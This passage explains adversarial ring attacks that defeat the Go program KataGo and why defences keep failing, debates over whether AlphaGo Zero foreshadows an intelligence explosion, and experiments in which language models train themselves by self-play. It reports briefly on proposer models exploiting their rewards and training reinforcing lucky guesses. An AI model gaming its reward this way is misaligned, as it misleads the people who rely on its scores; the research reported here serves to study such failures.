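The researchers then trained a new adversary against this protected version and found a more serious attack. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. At 4,096 simulations per move, ordinary KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97% of games against it. The adversary still won 72% of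 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training this adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones. A human professional with that lead would almost never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks against several of the best Go programs.

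### Why the weakness is hard to remove

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its self-play in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move. Each later defence met a similar fate. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three, each time training a new adversary against the defended program:

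| Defence | New adversary's win rate at 65,536 simulations per move |
|---|---|
| KataGo's training on known ring positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender | 42% |
| A vision transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network | 78% |

The nine-round defender had learned to beat every earlier attacker in the series, usually by a wide margin. The final attacker used a slightly different ring, which a person can handle as easily as the others, and needed only 26% as much compute as the defender. A separate adversary found a different weakness in KataGo's December 2023 network. The network would needlessly give away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then prevented it from recapturing. That attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations per move, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

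KataGo's older networks combine information from small patches of the board. Its developer had suggested that they therefore learned a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained it through self-play to about top human level, and it had the same weakness, so KataGo's switch to transformers in 2026 is not enough reason to assume that the problem has gone away.

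With the network type largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, although they could not exclude a more general weakness of deep learning. In self-play, both sides share the same mistaken judgement. If neither side tries to surround a ring, the mistake loses no games and nothing in training corrects it. Idealised forms of self-play provably approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the proofs do not cover a real program with a finite network and a limited number of games. According to KataGo's own project description, reproduced in Le Bottin Linux's *KataGo*, outside data still helps with situations that occur in human games but not in self-play.

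The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against known attacks also took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that finding attacks faster, or training against a varied population of opponents, might eventually close the gap.

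### How strong KataGo remains in ordinary play

KataGo is a strong Go player despite these attacks. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it for about three years before Wang and colleagues found the ring attack, and the researchers knew of nobody who had used the attack earlier. Self-play can therefore produce a player that is very strong on average but still makes serious mistakes in positions that ordinary games rarely reach.

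In July 2026 KataGo played a three-game match against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player. Shin started each game with two free stones because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals, but Shin won the last two games after losing the first.

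The time limits favoured Shin, who had five hours per game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Two stones are worth a lead of about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin won by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so KataGo made up part of the deficit even in the games it lost. Shin avoided complicated fights and protected his early lead, which is ordinary good play with a handicap, unlike the ring attack. Under these conditions, the best human player could still win games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, even after more than five years of further self-play and repeated redesigns.

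## Was AlphaGo Zero evidence that AI progress could become explosive?

AlphaGo Zero was good evidence that AI can overtake people very quickly in a single field. It was much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because it never had to design a better AI. People disagree about how much weaker. In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side of an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson, and Hanson replied that it was hardly evidence.

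### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again live in 2011, according to the online forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design could quickly outpace the rest of the world. Hanson agreed that an economy run on AI could grow faster than today's but doubted that one small system could outgrow everyone else combined.

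Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about what Hanson called architecture, the basic design of a thinking system. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky recalled that Hanson thought architecture mattered less than the knowledge built up in each field and the components that specialised companies would make. If so, AI should spread through the economy one field at a time, with no company getting far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that better architecture seemed to have made an enormous difference between humans and chimpanzees. Hanson answered that this was a one-time gain that let humans start accumulating knowledge through culture.

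### Yudkowsky's case

AlphaGo Zero surpassed earlier versions of AlphaGo that had used human knowledge, even though it used none of the standard corner sequences, tactics and teaching that people had built up over centuries of Go. If a lack of accumulated knowledge were what holds AI back, it should have struggled. Yudkowsky had said in the debate that "our accumulated skills are crap", and he thought the result supported this. For Go he was mostly right, since a program could become superhuman without human knowledge of the game. That knowledge still had some value, as KataGo's Go-specific shortcuts showed.

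Yudkowsky also stressed how much simpler AlphaGo Zero was than its predecessors. Hanson's view implied that a strong program would need components from many companies, yet a single laboratory had pulled far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that if others could not copy the program, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's skill at using existing ideas, or both. But other groups learned to build similar programs, such as KataGo.

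The speed impressed Yudkowsky too. Go programs had never come close to beating a professional, and two years later they were far stronger than any human. His main argument in 2008 had been about AI that improves itself, but here people had improved and simplified the design. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He had not foreseen this, and he admitted losing money by betting against it.

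Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" and that Go is a closed system. The rules contain everything a player needs, so a program can learn by playing itself without collecting facts about the world. But people had the same rules and still needed centuries to learn less than AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He argued that Hanson could keep expecting slow progress only by assuming that the real world is full of important facts that even a very fast-thinking AI could not discover quickly or absorb quickly from people, although people learn them from each other. Yudkowsky wanted to write this assumption down so that later evidence could test it.

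### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that outperform people. Computers sort lists far better than anyone can, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a formula to data, predicts better than people on many kinds of problem. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but doubted that it was the last one anyone would need, or even close to the last.

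Hanson argued that most practical problems need complicated combinations of simple tools, and that the hard part is usually managing the complexity. An airline's booking system, for example, has to sort flights by price, but it also has to handle thousands of details about fares, refunds and missed connections, so a better sorting method would barely improve it. He argued that architecture can matter a lot in a single tool, but in a broad system it "matters a lot less than does lots of complex detail". He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of the strongest broad systems, of which the human brain was arguably the only example so far.

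Hanson also described how he could be wrong. With enough good tools, a few obvious combinations of them might do almost any job at human level. The first team to find the last missing tool might gain an enormous advantage over the rest of the world. He did not expect this, but he accepted that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

Some readers objected that AlphaGo Zero must be at least weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Hanson compared it to a large terrorist attack, which is evidence that attacks are getting worse, while every day without one is evidence that they aren't. Taken together, the evidence may cancel out. Suppose powerful simple tools appear in 20% of years if Yudkowsky is right and 10% if Hanson is. A year with such a tool doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, and a year without one multiplies them by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. After one year with such a tool and six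 without, the odds are almost back where they started.

This comparison assumes that AlphaGo Zero was an isolated discovery. One reader pointed out that the same kind of neural network had already greatly affected image recognition and learned to play Atari video games, so Go was perhaps the third or fourth case. If one tool keeps replacing complicated systems that people built by hand, then fewer problems need complicated combinations of tools than Hanson thought. Another reader, who found Hanson more convincing overall, suggested that it would count strongly for Yudkowsky if AI systems kept gaining capability for many years without becoming more complex.

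### From Go to an explosion, step by step

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson set out every step between AlphaGo Zero and an intelligence explosion led by one system. The argument needs at least five premises:

1. *A simple learning method can quickly overtake centuries of human knowledge in a difficult field.* AlphaGo Zero showed this for Go, and AlphaZero did much the same in chess and shogi.
2. *Such a method also works in fields without exact rules and a clear winner, including AI research.* AlphaGo Zero is no direct evidence for this, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and always knows who won.
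3. *One system can gain enough different skills to outpace the rest of the world.* AlphaGo Zero had one skill, and other groups soon built similar programs. An explosion that many companies drove together would not need this premise.
4. *An AI that is better than people at AI research can build a successor that is better still.* AlphaGo Zero did no AI research, so it did not test this.
5. *Each round of improvement helps the next one enough for progress to keep speeding up without more people or chips.* AlphaGo Zero does not support this either. Its rating curve flattened, although people had fixed its network and learning algorithm.

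Only the last two premises involve recursion, and Yudkowsky did not offer AlphaGo Zero as evidence for them. His post was about how fast capabilities can grow. He made this distinction himself two months later in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He wrote there that the gains in Go had come without anything he would "remotely consider as seed AI", his term for an AI that starts a chain of self-improvement.

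In 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that his early writing had focused too much on recursion. Yudkowsky answered that recursion had been his most powerful argument against Hanson, and that he had missed a more boring route to rapid progress, in which developers apply thousands of chips to a method that already works. He had always meant recursion to explain how AI might go far beyond human level, not how it would reach human level. Rapid progress up to human level therefore makes Hanson's position harder to defend, but it does not test Yudkowsky's claim about recursion.

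Popular accounts often miss this distinction. In a recent Scientific American article, Deni Ellis Béchard goes straight from AlphaGo Zero's training to Good's idea of a system intelligent enough to rewrite itself, but AlphaGo Zero never rewrote itself. Béchard does add that today's coding systems still rely on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes count as progress. DeepMind's researchers did all of that for AlphaGo Zero.

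### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017, a month after the exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson. He argued that no individual can design an AI more intelligent than themselves, and that doing so takes a whole civilisation, with countless people and the books, computers and mathematics they have built up over a long time. In his view, an AI would be one more contributor to this process, so it couldn't design an AI more intelligent than itself on its own either.

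In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky pointed out that the same reasoning fails for Go. Human skill at Go also depends on a civilisation's teachers and records of past games. Even the most talented person could not expect to beat a professional after working out the game alone, but AlphaGo Zero learned to do so in three days. He saw no strong reason why a more general system could not overtake people at reasoning or scientific research in the same way, and asked what makes building AI a special case.

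AlphaGo Zero refutes the general rule that no single system can outdo what a civilisation has accumulated, but the rule may still hold for AI research. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in days and learn the correct result of each one, whereas testing an idea in AI research can mean training a whole new model. And although AlphaGo Zero overtook civilisation's knowledge of Go, it made no use of the knowledge people needed to build it, which came from decades of work on tree search, neural networks and chips, much as Chollet described.

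Chollet also argued that general intelligence does not exist, because every intelligence is specialised for particular problems. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes a vast number of problems with no pattern, while the real world is full of patterns. He gave the example of predicting coin flips. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. A program that learns from earlier flips soon does almost as well on that coin, and it can adapt to a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.

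The learning program is more general in a useful sense, just as a human is more general than an octopus. Yudkowsky's reply therefore counts against the claim that generality is impossible, but it does not show that training like AlphaGo Zero's would produce a general system, because AlphaGo Zero learned only Go.

Chollet's argument about bottlenecks matters more for recursive self-improvement. He observed that many systems already improve themselves. For instance, better manufacturing robots can make better robots, and scientific discoveries lead to better tools for science. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he said such systems typically do not explode, because improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. In his essay, he described scientific progress as roughly linear and wrote that physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950.

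Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks, because people keep finding ways around them. He also noted that some feedback loops, such as the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, are far faster than others. But he broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, and blamed human bureaucracies for its slow progress.

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky also made a rough guess that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but their computers stayed the same, bottlenecks might limit the speedup in progress to 50-fold. Even that would fit 50 years of research into one. He and Chollet both expected bottlenecks but disagreed about how severe they would be. AlphaGo Zero can't settle that disagreement because its training had few bottlenecks. Each game needed only computing, so AlphaGo Zero never had to wait for a laboratory, a factory or another person.

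### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Yudkowsky later had a similar dispute with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to transform the world more gradually. Christiano had predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. In an online conversation about this prediction (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky said that people who believe such arguments get "caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". GPT-3 was OpenAI's 2020 language model, and AlphaFold 2 is a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo had added only a few new ideas to existing technology, yet Go programs suddenly became much stronger, and that a small technical step towards general AI might have an equally large effect.

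Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the jump, and the two later went through the figures with Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher. Go programs had improved by about one stone (roughly 230 Elo points) a year since 1980. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, only slightly ahead of that trend.

AlphaGo Zero was much further ahead of schedule. It was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012, and Christiano put the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year. That is 16 years' worth of progress in about five years, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead. Christiano reduced this to between seven and nine years to allow for better hardware and because self-play tends to inflate ratings. His final best guess was about ten years, which he agreed was a lot more than his first estimate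 of five or six.

Yudkowsky suspected that someone could have chosen stones as the measure of progress in hindsight because they made it look smooth. Christiano replied that he was using a stone to mean a fixed number of Elo points, and that his graph of the trend dated from 2014. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains Yudkowsky's broader concern that progress can look gradual once people know what to measure, even if it didn't look gradual beforehand.

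Forecasts from the time suggest that AlphaGo surprised people. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that, at the recent rate of progress, Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. By then most of the surprise had passed, because people had heard about its win over the European champion. Just before the match, two public forecasting sites gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. The details were still hard to predict. Yudkowsky (2016) added a note to his analysis of the match saying that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had partly invalidated it.

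AlphaGo Zero was therefore well ahead of the trend, even by Christiano's own estimate. He attributed this to how little effort had gone into Go programs before DeepMind arrived. Zen, a leading program, was mostly the work of one programmer. In Christiano's view, a large laboratory can "pull an AlphaGo" when it takes over from people like that. He argued that large jumps are common in neglected fields but rare where many people are competing for a lot of money, because the competitors have already found the easy improvements. He expected AI research to be very crowded long before AI could transform the world.

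Yudkowsky answered that the decisive advance might come from an area of AI that few people were working on. In November 2021, he and Christiano argued over a possible example, EfficientZero, a program that built on MuZero and learned Atari games from about two hours of play. By one estimate, an efficient version of MuZero would have needed four times as much play. Yudkowsky thought at first that EfficientZero disproved Christiano's view. Christiano replied that progress on this task had already been about fourfold in one recent year and twofold in the next, and that few people were working on it.

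This explanation could easily become impossible to disprove, since one could call any field neglected after a jump happens there. Christiano tried to avoid this by saying in advance that big commercial applications from clever insights in uncrowded fields would seriously challenge his view. He complained that Yudkowsky would not make comparable predictions. Yudkowsky said his view left most of the future hard to predict, which makes it difficult to count AlphaGo as a success for that view.

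The two disagreed less about recursive improvement than their dispute suggests. Christiano agreed that "if AI-improving-AI was like AlphaZero, then it would happen extremely fast" (Christiano et al.), but he did not expect it to be like AlphaZero. He expected AI to help people with research first, and to take over only when it could make progress faster than they could. At that point, he argued, its pace should be close to the pace people had already reached.

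Christiano expected progress to speed up from there. In his example, AI capability doubles once a year while humans lead the research. After AI takes over the research, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, all the doublings after AI took over would fit within a year. So a gradual start can still lead to an explosion. Christiano mainly objected to the idea that the explosion would come without years of warning from slower, weaker versions of the same process.

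### What large language models add

The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. They don't neatly fit either Yudkowsky's or Hanson's predictions.

The breadth of language models counts against Hanson's view. One network can translate, write code and answer questions in many fields without a separate component for each. In the 2021 conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky listed GPT-3's generality among the developments that he thought had refuted Hanson. OpenAI built GPT-3 with much the same method as GPT-2, but on a far larger scale, so it met the test of gaining capability without much more complexity.

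The systems in use in 2026 are more complex. They combine a model with tools and supporting software, and people engineer the model in many stages. Hanson expected this kind of complexity, but he expected it to be spread across many specialised systems, and much of it instead supports one general model.

Language models also need the accumulated human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without, because they learn about subjects such as history, medicine and programming from human writing. Hanson was right that this knowledge matters, but he also expected AI to advance slowly, field by field. Language models instead learned from the records of many fields in a single training process. Yudkowsky asked in 2017 whether AI could quickly absorb what people had taken centuries to learn, and language models have largely done so with knowledge that people have written down.

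Yudkowsky still underestimated the approach. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano about GPT-3 and early coding assistants, he described GPT-3 as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". He thought AI might still need a deeper general ability, like the one that separates humans from chimpanzees, before it could transform the world. He also said he would have no right to be very surprised if coding models either stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two.

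Christiano predicted more specifically that there would be "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming significantly well before any explosion. That is close to what has happened, although the assistants improved faster than "slightly" suggests, and Claude quickly came to write most of the new code at Anthropic. No company has pulled ahead of the rest as DeepMind did in Go. The evidence so far favours Christiano over Yudkowsky on how AI would reach its present level.

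AlphaGo Zero does not settle the disagreement about what happens once AI can do the research alone. Language models are more relevant to that question because they can take part in AI research by editing the code that trains other models. But they learned most of their skills from people, and AlphaGo Zero became superhuman only by learning from its own games. To go as far beyond human ability in research, language models would need some comparable way to learn things that nobody has written down.

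## Can language models teach themselves as AlphaZero did?

Language models can improve by solving problems they wrote themselves, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. None of the models described here started from nothing as AlphaZero did, and in several experiments the gains stopped or reversed within a few rounds. How far this can go depends largely on the verifier, which is whatever decides whether an answer is good. The rules of Go are a perfect verifier, but most tasks people give language models have nothing comparable.

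### Reasoning models and the AlphaZero recipe

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing, sometimes at length, before it answers. OpenAI introduced o1, the first well-known one, in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, that December. Longer reasoning takes more computation and usually gives better answers, just as AlphaZero plays better with a longer search.

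Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in January 2025 that much of the point of o1 was to produce training data. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), Branwen wrote that every problem o1 solves "is now a training data point for an o3". If o1 reaches the right answer after several dead ends, its developers can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the remaining steps, so that it reaches the answer more directly and can use its long reasoning on harder problems.

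Branwen compared the progress from GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary chat model, to o3 with watching AlphaGo's rating curve climb. Branwen also drew on Jones's experiments with Hex. More search helps immediately, but the returns shrink, and eventually it is more effective to train a better network and search with that instead. Branwen was inferring OpenAI's methods from outside the company, and acknowledged that this kind of training might be a trick that raises scores only once.

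The philosopher Toby Ord described the same idea more formally a month later in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). His version has four steps:

1. Start with a model that answers quickly, without much reasoning.
2. Amplify it by letting it reason at length, which gives better answers at a higher cost.
3. Distil the result by training a new model to give those better answers directly.
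4. Repeat the process with the new model.

AlphaGo Zero's training fits this description, with tree search as the amplifier, and it continued until the network had little left to learn from the search. Ord thought a language model might also improve a lot before reaching that point, and that this would arguably be a form of recursive self-improvement. He was far from sure it would work, because the gains might end early, each new model might have to be much larger than the last to absorb what it was learning, or the engineering might take years. Even if it worked, people would still choose the learning algorithm and decide what counts as a good answer, so this would be a training loop spread over several models.

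Developers already use a simpler version of AlphaZero's method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and the learning algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. This works only on problems the model can already solve occasionally. With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 81% if the model succeeds 10% of the time, but only 1.6% if it succeeds 0.1% of the time.

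### Which parts carry over

| In AlphaZero | In a language model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A network with random parameters | A model trained on a huge collection of human writing | A start without human knowledge |
| Tree search over legal moves | Long written reasoning, or many attempts at one problem | Exact knowledge of what each step leads to |
| Training the network to match the search | Training on the attempts that passed the check | Very little |
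| Rules that decide who won | Running code, a proof checker or a known answer | A reliable verifier for most other work |
| An equally strong opponent | A second role that writes problems of suitable difficulty | A guarantee that the problems are valid and varied |

AlphaZero's search proved hard to copy in language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek and others reported in early 2025 that searching step by step, or rewarding each step, did not work well for general reasoning. To train reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, they let the model write freely and checked only the final answer. But a model can reach a correct answer through a lucky guess or a faulty argument, and training then reinforces the guessing or the bad reasoning.

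AlphaProof, a mathematics system that DeepMind announced in July 2024, is the closest match to AlphaZero. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm and writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean serves the same purpose as the rules of Go, because any proof it accepts is correct, however AlphaProof found it.

AlphaProof also needed a large supply of problems. DeepMind had another language model translate about a million of them from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Mistranslations did little harm, since the result was usually still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof trained on each proof it found, which prepared it for harder problems.

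At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached the score of a silver medallist. People translated the contest problems into Lean for it, and it took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six. It used this time much as AlphaZero would, generating variations of the contest problem, proving those it could, and training on the proofs until it could solve the original.

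### How a model can write its own problems

AlphaProof started from problems that people had written. In proposer–solver self-play, the language model writes the problems too. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a single model for both roles and had it write small programming puzzles. One round of training goes like this:

1. As the proposer, the model sees a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a different one, consisting of a short program and an input.
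2. The system runs the program twice in Python. If the program crashes, gives two different outputs or uses a forbidden package, the system discards the puzzle. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the puzzle.
3. As the solver, the model attempts the puzzle several times. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
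4. Python checks the attempts, and both roles receive their rewards.
5. The learning algorithm updates the model's parameters using the results from both roles.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward r depends on s, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeded:

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer earns 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts, and 0.5 if it succeeds in four. A puzzle that the solver always or never gets right earns nothing, because the solver can't learn by comparing good attempts with bad ones. Without this exception, the proposer could earn the highest reward by writing impossible puzzles.

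AlphaZero doesn't need such a formula because its opponent is always a copy of itself. A proposer has to learn what is difficult for the solver and keep adjusting as the solver improves.

### What four systems achieved

*Absolute Zero* used no human-written problems apart from one trivial example, a program that returns its input unchanged. It raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on standard tests of programming and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although the model had practised only on code. Larger models improved more, with gains of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

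These gains look less remarkable beside those from conventional training. Zhao and colleagues also used self-play to train Qwen2.5, a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, and its score rose from 39.8 to about 46.8. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had already released a version trained conventionally to follow instructions, which scored 46.7. Self-play used no human examples and did about as well as the conventional training.

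*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes the code checker. It uses two copies of a model, one to write mathematics problems and one to solve them. In each round, the first copy writes 8,000 problems and the second answers each of them ten times. The system treats the most common answer as correct and keeps a problem only if that answer came up three to seven times. The solver therefore trains on problems it finds hard, using answers that nothing outside the model has checked.

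Three rounds of this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 42.6 to about 49. Training the same model on human-labelled problems gave about 50.6, so the unchecked answers were at first nearly as useful as human labels.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents. The proposer writes a question whose answer is in the passage, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. Early in training, given a passage about the solar system, the proposer wrote a question about the diameter of the Moon, which the passage stated. Much later, given the same passage, it wrote a problem about an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse, and the solver had to work out how far away the star was.

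In *Search Self-play*, the model learns to answer questions by using a search engine. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) give the proposer an answer from a prepared list, such as a person's name. The proposer searches for facts about it and writes a question that leads to that answer. The proposer could win by asking questions that make no sense, so the solver first has to answer using the proposer's search results, mixed with irrelevant documents. If it succeeds, the question counts as valid, and the solver then has to find the answer through its own searches. Lu and colleagues report gains across their benchmarks, both for models new to this kind of training and for existing search agents.

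| System | Starting model | Average before and after | Length of training | What came from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 40.2 to 50.4 | One continuous run | Python |
| R-Zero | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.6 to about 49 | Three rounds | Nothing after the starting model |
| SPICE | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 35.8 to 44.9 | 640 steps | 20,000 documents |
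| Search Self-play | Several models and search agents | Gains across benchmarks | Repeated updates | A search engine and a list of answers |

The averages in the table come from different sets of tests, so they do not show which system is best. For a fairer comparison, Liu and colleagues reran the two older methods, R-Zero and Absolute Zero, on the same 4-billion-parameter model and the same tests as SPICE. R-Zero scored 39.5, Absolute Zero 40.7 and SPICE 44.9.

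The best way to reward the proposer is still unclear. R-Zero and SPICE both give the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time, while Absolute Zero gives higher rewards for harder puzzles. When Liu and colleagues tried all three formulas in SPICE, Absolute Zero's did worst. But in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave Absolute Zero a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, and accuracy fell by 2%. The best formula evidently depends on the rest of the system.

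### Why the gains stop

In R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter model stopped improving after the third round. Its average score fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth, which was still above its starting level. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round and then declined. Every model size that Huang and colleagues tested eventually got worse, but the larger models took longer to start declining.

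One cause is that the labels, which were the solver's most common answers, became less accurate as the problems got harder. With GPT-4o as the judge, the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. In a separate check with Google's Gemini as the judge, it fell from 71% to 42% by the fourth. A Go program does not face this problem, because working out who won does not get harder as the players get stronger.

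Bad labels cannot be the whole explanation, however. The smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when fewer than half were. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models also lost variety. R-Zero penalises the proposer for writing similar problems, and removing this penalty lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 3.3 points, about half of its total gain.

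Variety can disappear because rare things drop out of a sample. If a model uses a certain method in 1% of its answers, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of not including that method, and a new model trained only on that sample may never use it. Over many generations, such losses lead to model collapse, in which the output becomes narrower and less accurate. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, adds that errors in selecting data make the decline worse. The random noise in AlphaZero's search guards against a similar loss.

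The proposer can also learn to exploit its reward. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that identifies this as the cause of the plateau in long self-play runs. It also cites a finding that the filter for new problems affects stability more than the reward formula does. R-Zero's results are consistent with that finding. Its 4-billion-parameter model averaged 31.2 on general reasoning tests with the filter and 26.7 without it, only slightly above its starting score.

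Training can collapse even when the verifier is outside the model. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of programming problems and used a separate program to run the model's code and check whether it worked. The share of problems the model solved on the first try rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

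That was a single run, but Lin saw the same rise and fall in repeated runs with two sizes of model. After ten short training periods in a row, the 7-billion-parameter model solved an average of only 12% of the problems. Lin thinks the model became too specialised in patterns that had earned rewards, and lost some of its general ability to write code. A penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model did not help.

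Stopping each period soon after its peak and continuing from the best version raised the final average to 22%. AlphaGo Zero's check on new networks was a similar safeguard. A different learning algorithm also raised the final average, to 21%, but performance still fell by about 17 percentage points between the peak and the end of each period.

Lin's experiments used small models and mostly a very basic learning algorithm, so they do not show that collapse is inevitable. On some tests, *Absolute Zero*'s 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 steps. AlphaZero trained well without such a safeguard. But the experiments do show that reliable checking of its answers is not always enough to keep a language model improving.

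### Does new information from outside prevent collapse?

Many researchers think the problem is that the models learn only from themselves. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that most self-improvement loops level off quickly, and that even the most sophisticated still depend on outside tests. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat learning from a model's own output and judgement separately from learning through experience of something outside it, in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*.

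Liu and colleagues built SPICE around this distinction. They argue that self-play without outside information must eventually stall or collapse, for two reasons. Mistakes in the model's own questions and answers build up as it trains on them, and the proposer cannot ask about anything truly new because it has the same knowledge as the solver. Documents help with both problems by supplying answers that the model did not make up and facts that the solver may not know.

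The direct test is a comparison of SPICE with and without documents. The 4-billion-parameter model started at 35.8 and reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on the documents. The result supports the claim that outside information helps, but not the stronger claim that it prevents a collapse, because the version without documents did not collapse. SPICE also ran for a fixed 640 steps, so the comparison does not show how long its gains would have lasted.

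In Lin's results, the collapse happened despite an outside check on every answer. The model got nothing else from outside while it practised on the same kinds of problems, so a language model may need new material as well as a reliable verifier. AlphaZero had both in Go, because every game leads to new positions and the rules score all of them correctly.

SPICE gets its new material from documents that people wrote, so it can pass on human knowledge but has no obvious way to go far beyond it. A search engine gives access to many more documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026), a system similar to Search Self-play, also relies on one to keep its proposer and solver improving. Running code, by contrast, can reveal facts that nobody has written down, but it can only answer questions about what programs do.

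### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

A model's score can rise without the model becoming able to solve any new problems. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 10% of its attempts. With one attempt at each, it gets one right on average, but with 50 attempts at each, it would almost certainly solve all ten. Now suppose training raises its success rate to 60% on seven of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other three. Its score on a single attempt rises from 10% to 42%, but it can now solve only seven, however often it tries.

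Chae and colleagues used this kind of test on Absolute Zero's models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The trained models did better when they had few attempts at each problem, but with many attempts the original models did slightly better. The original models' advantage was not statistically significant, so the training may not have removed any abilities, but there was no sign that it had added any. The models' output also became less varied during training, as in other reinforcement learning of this kind.

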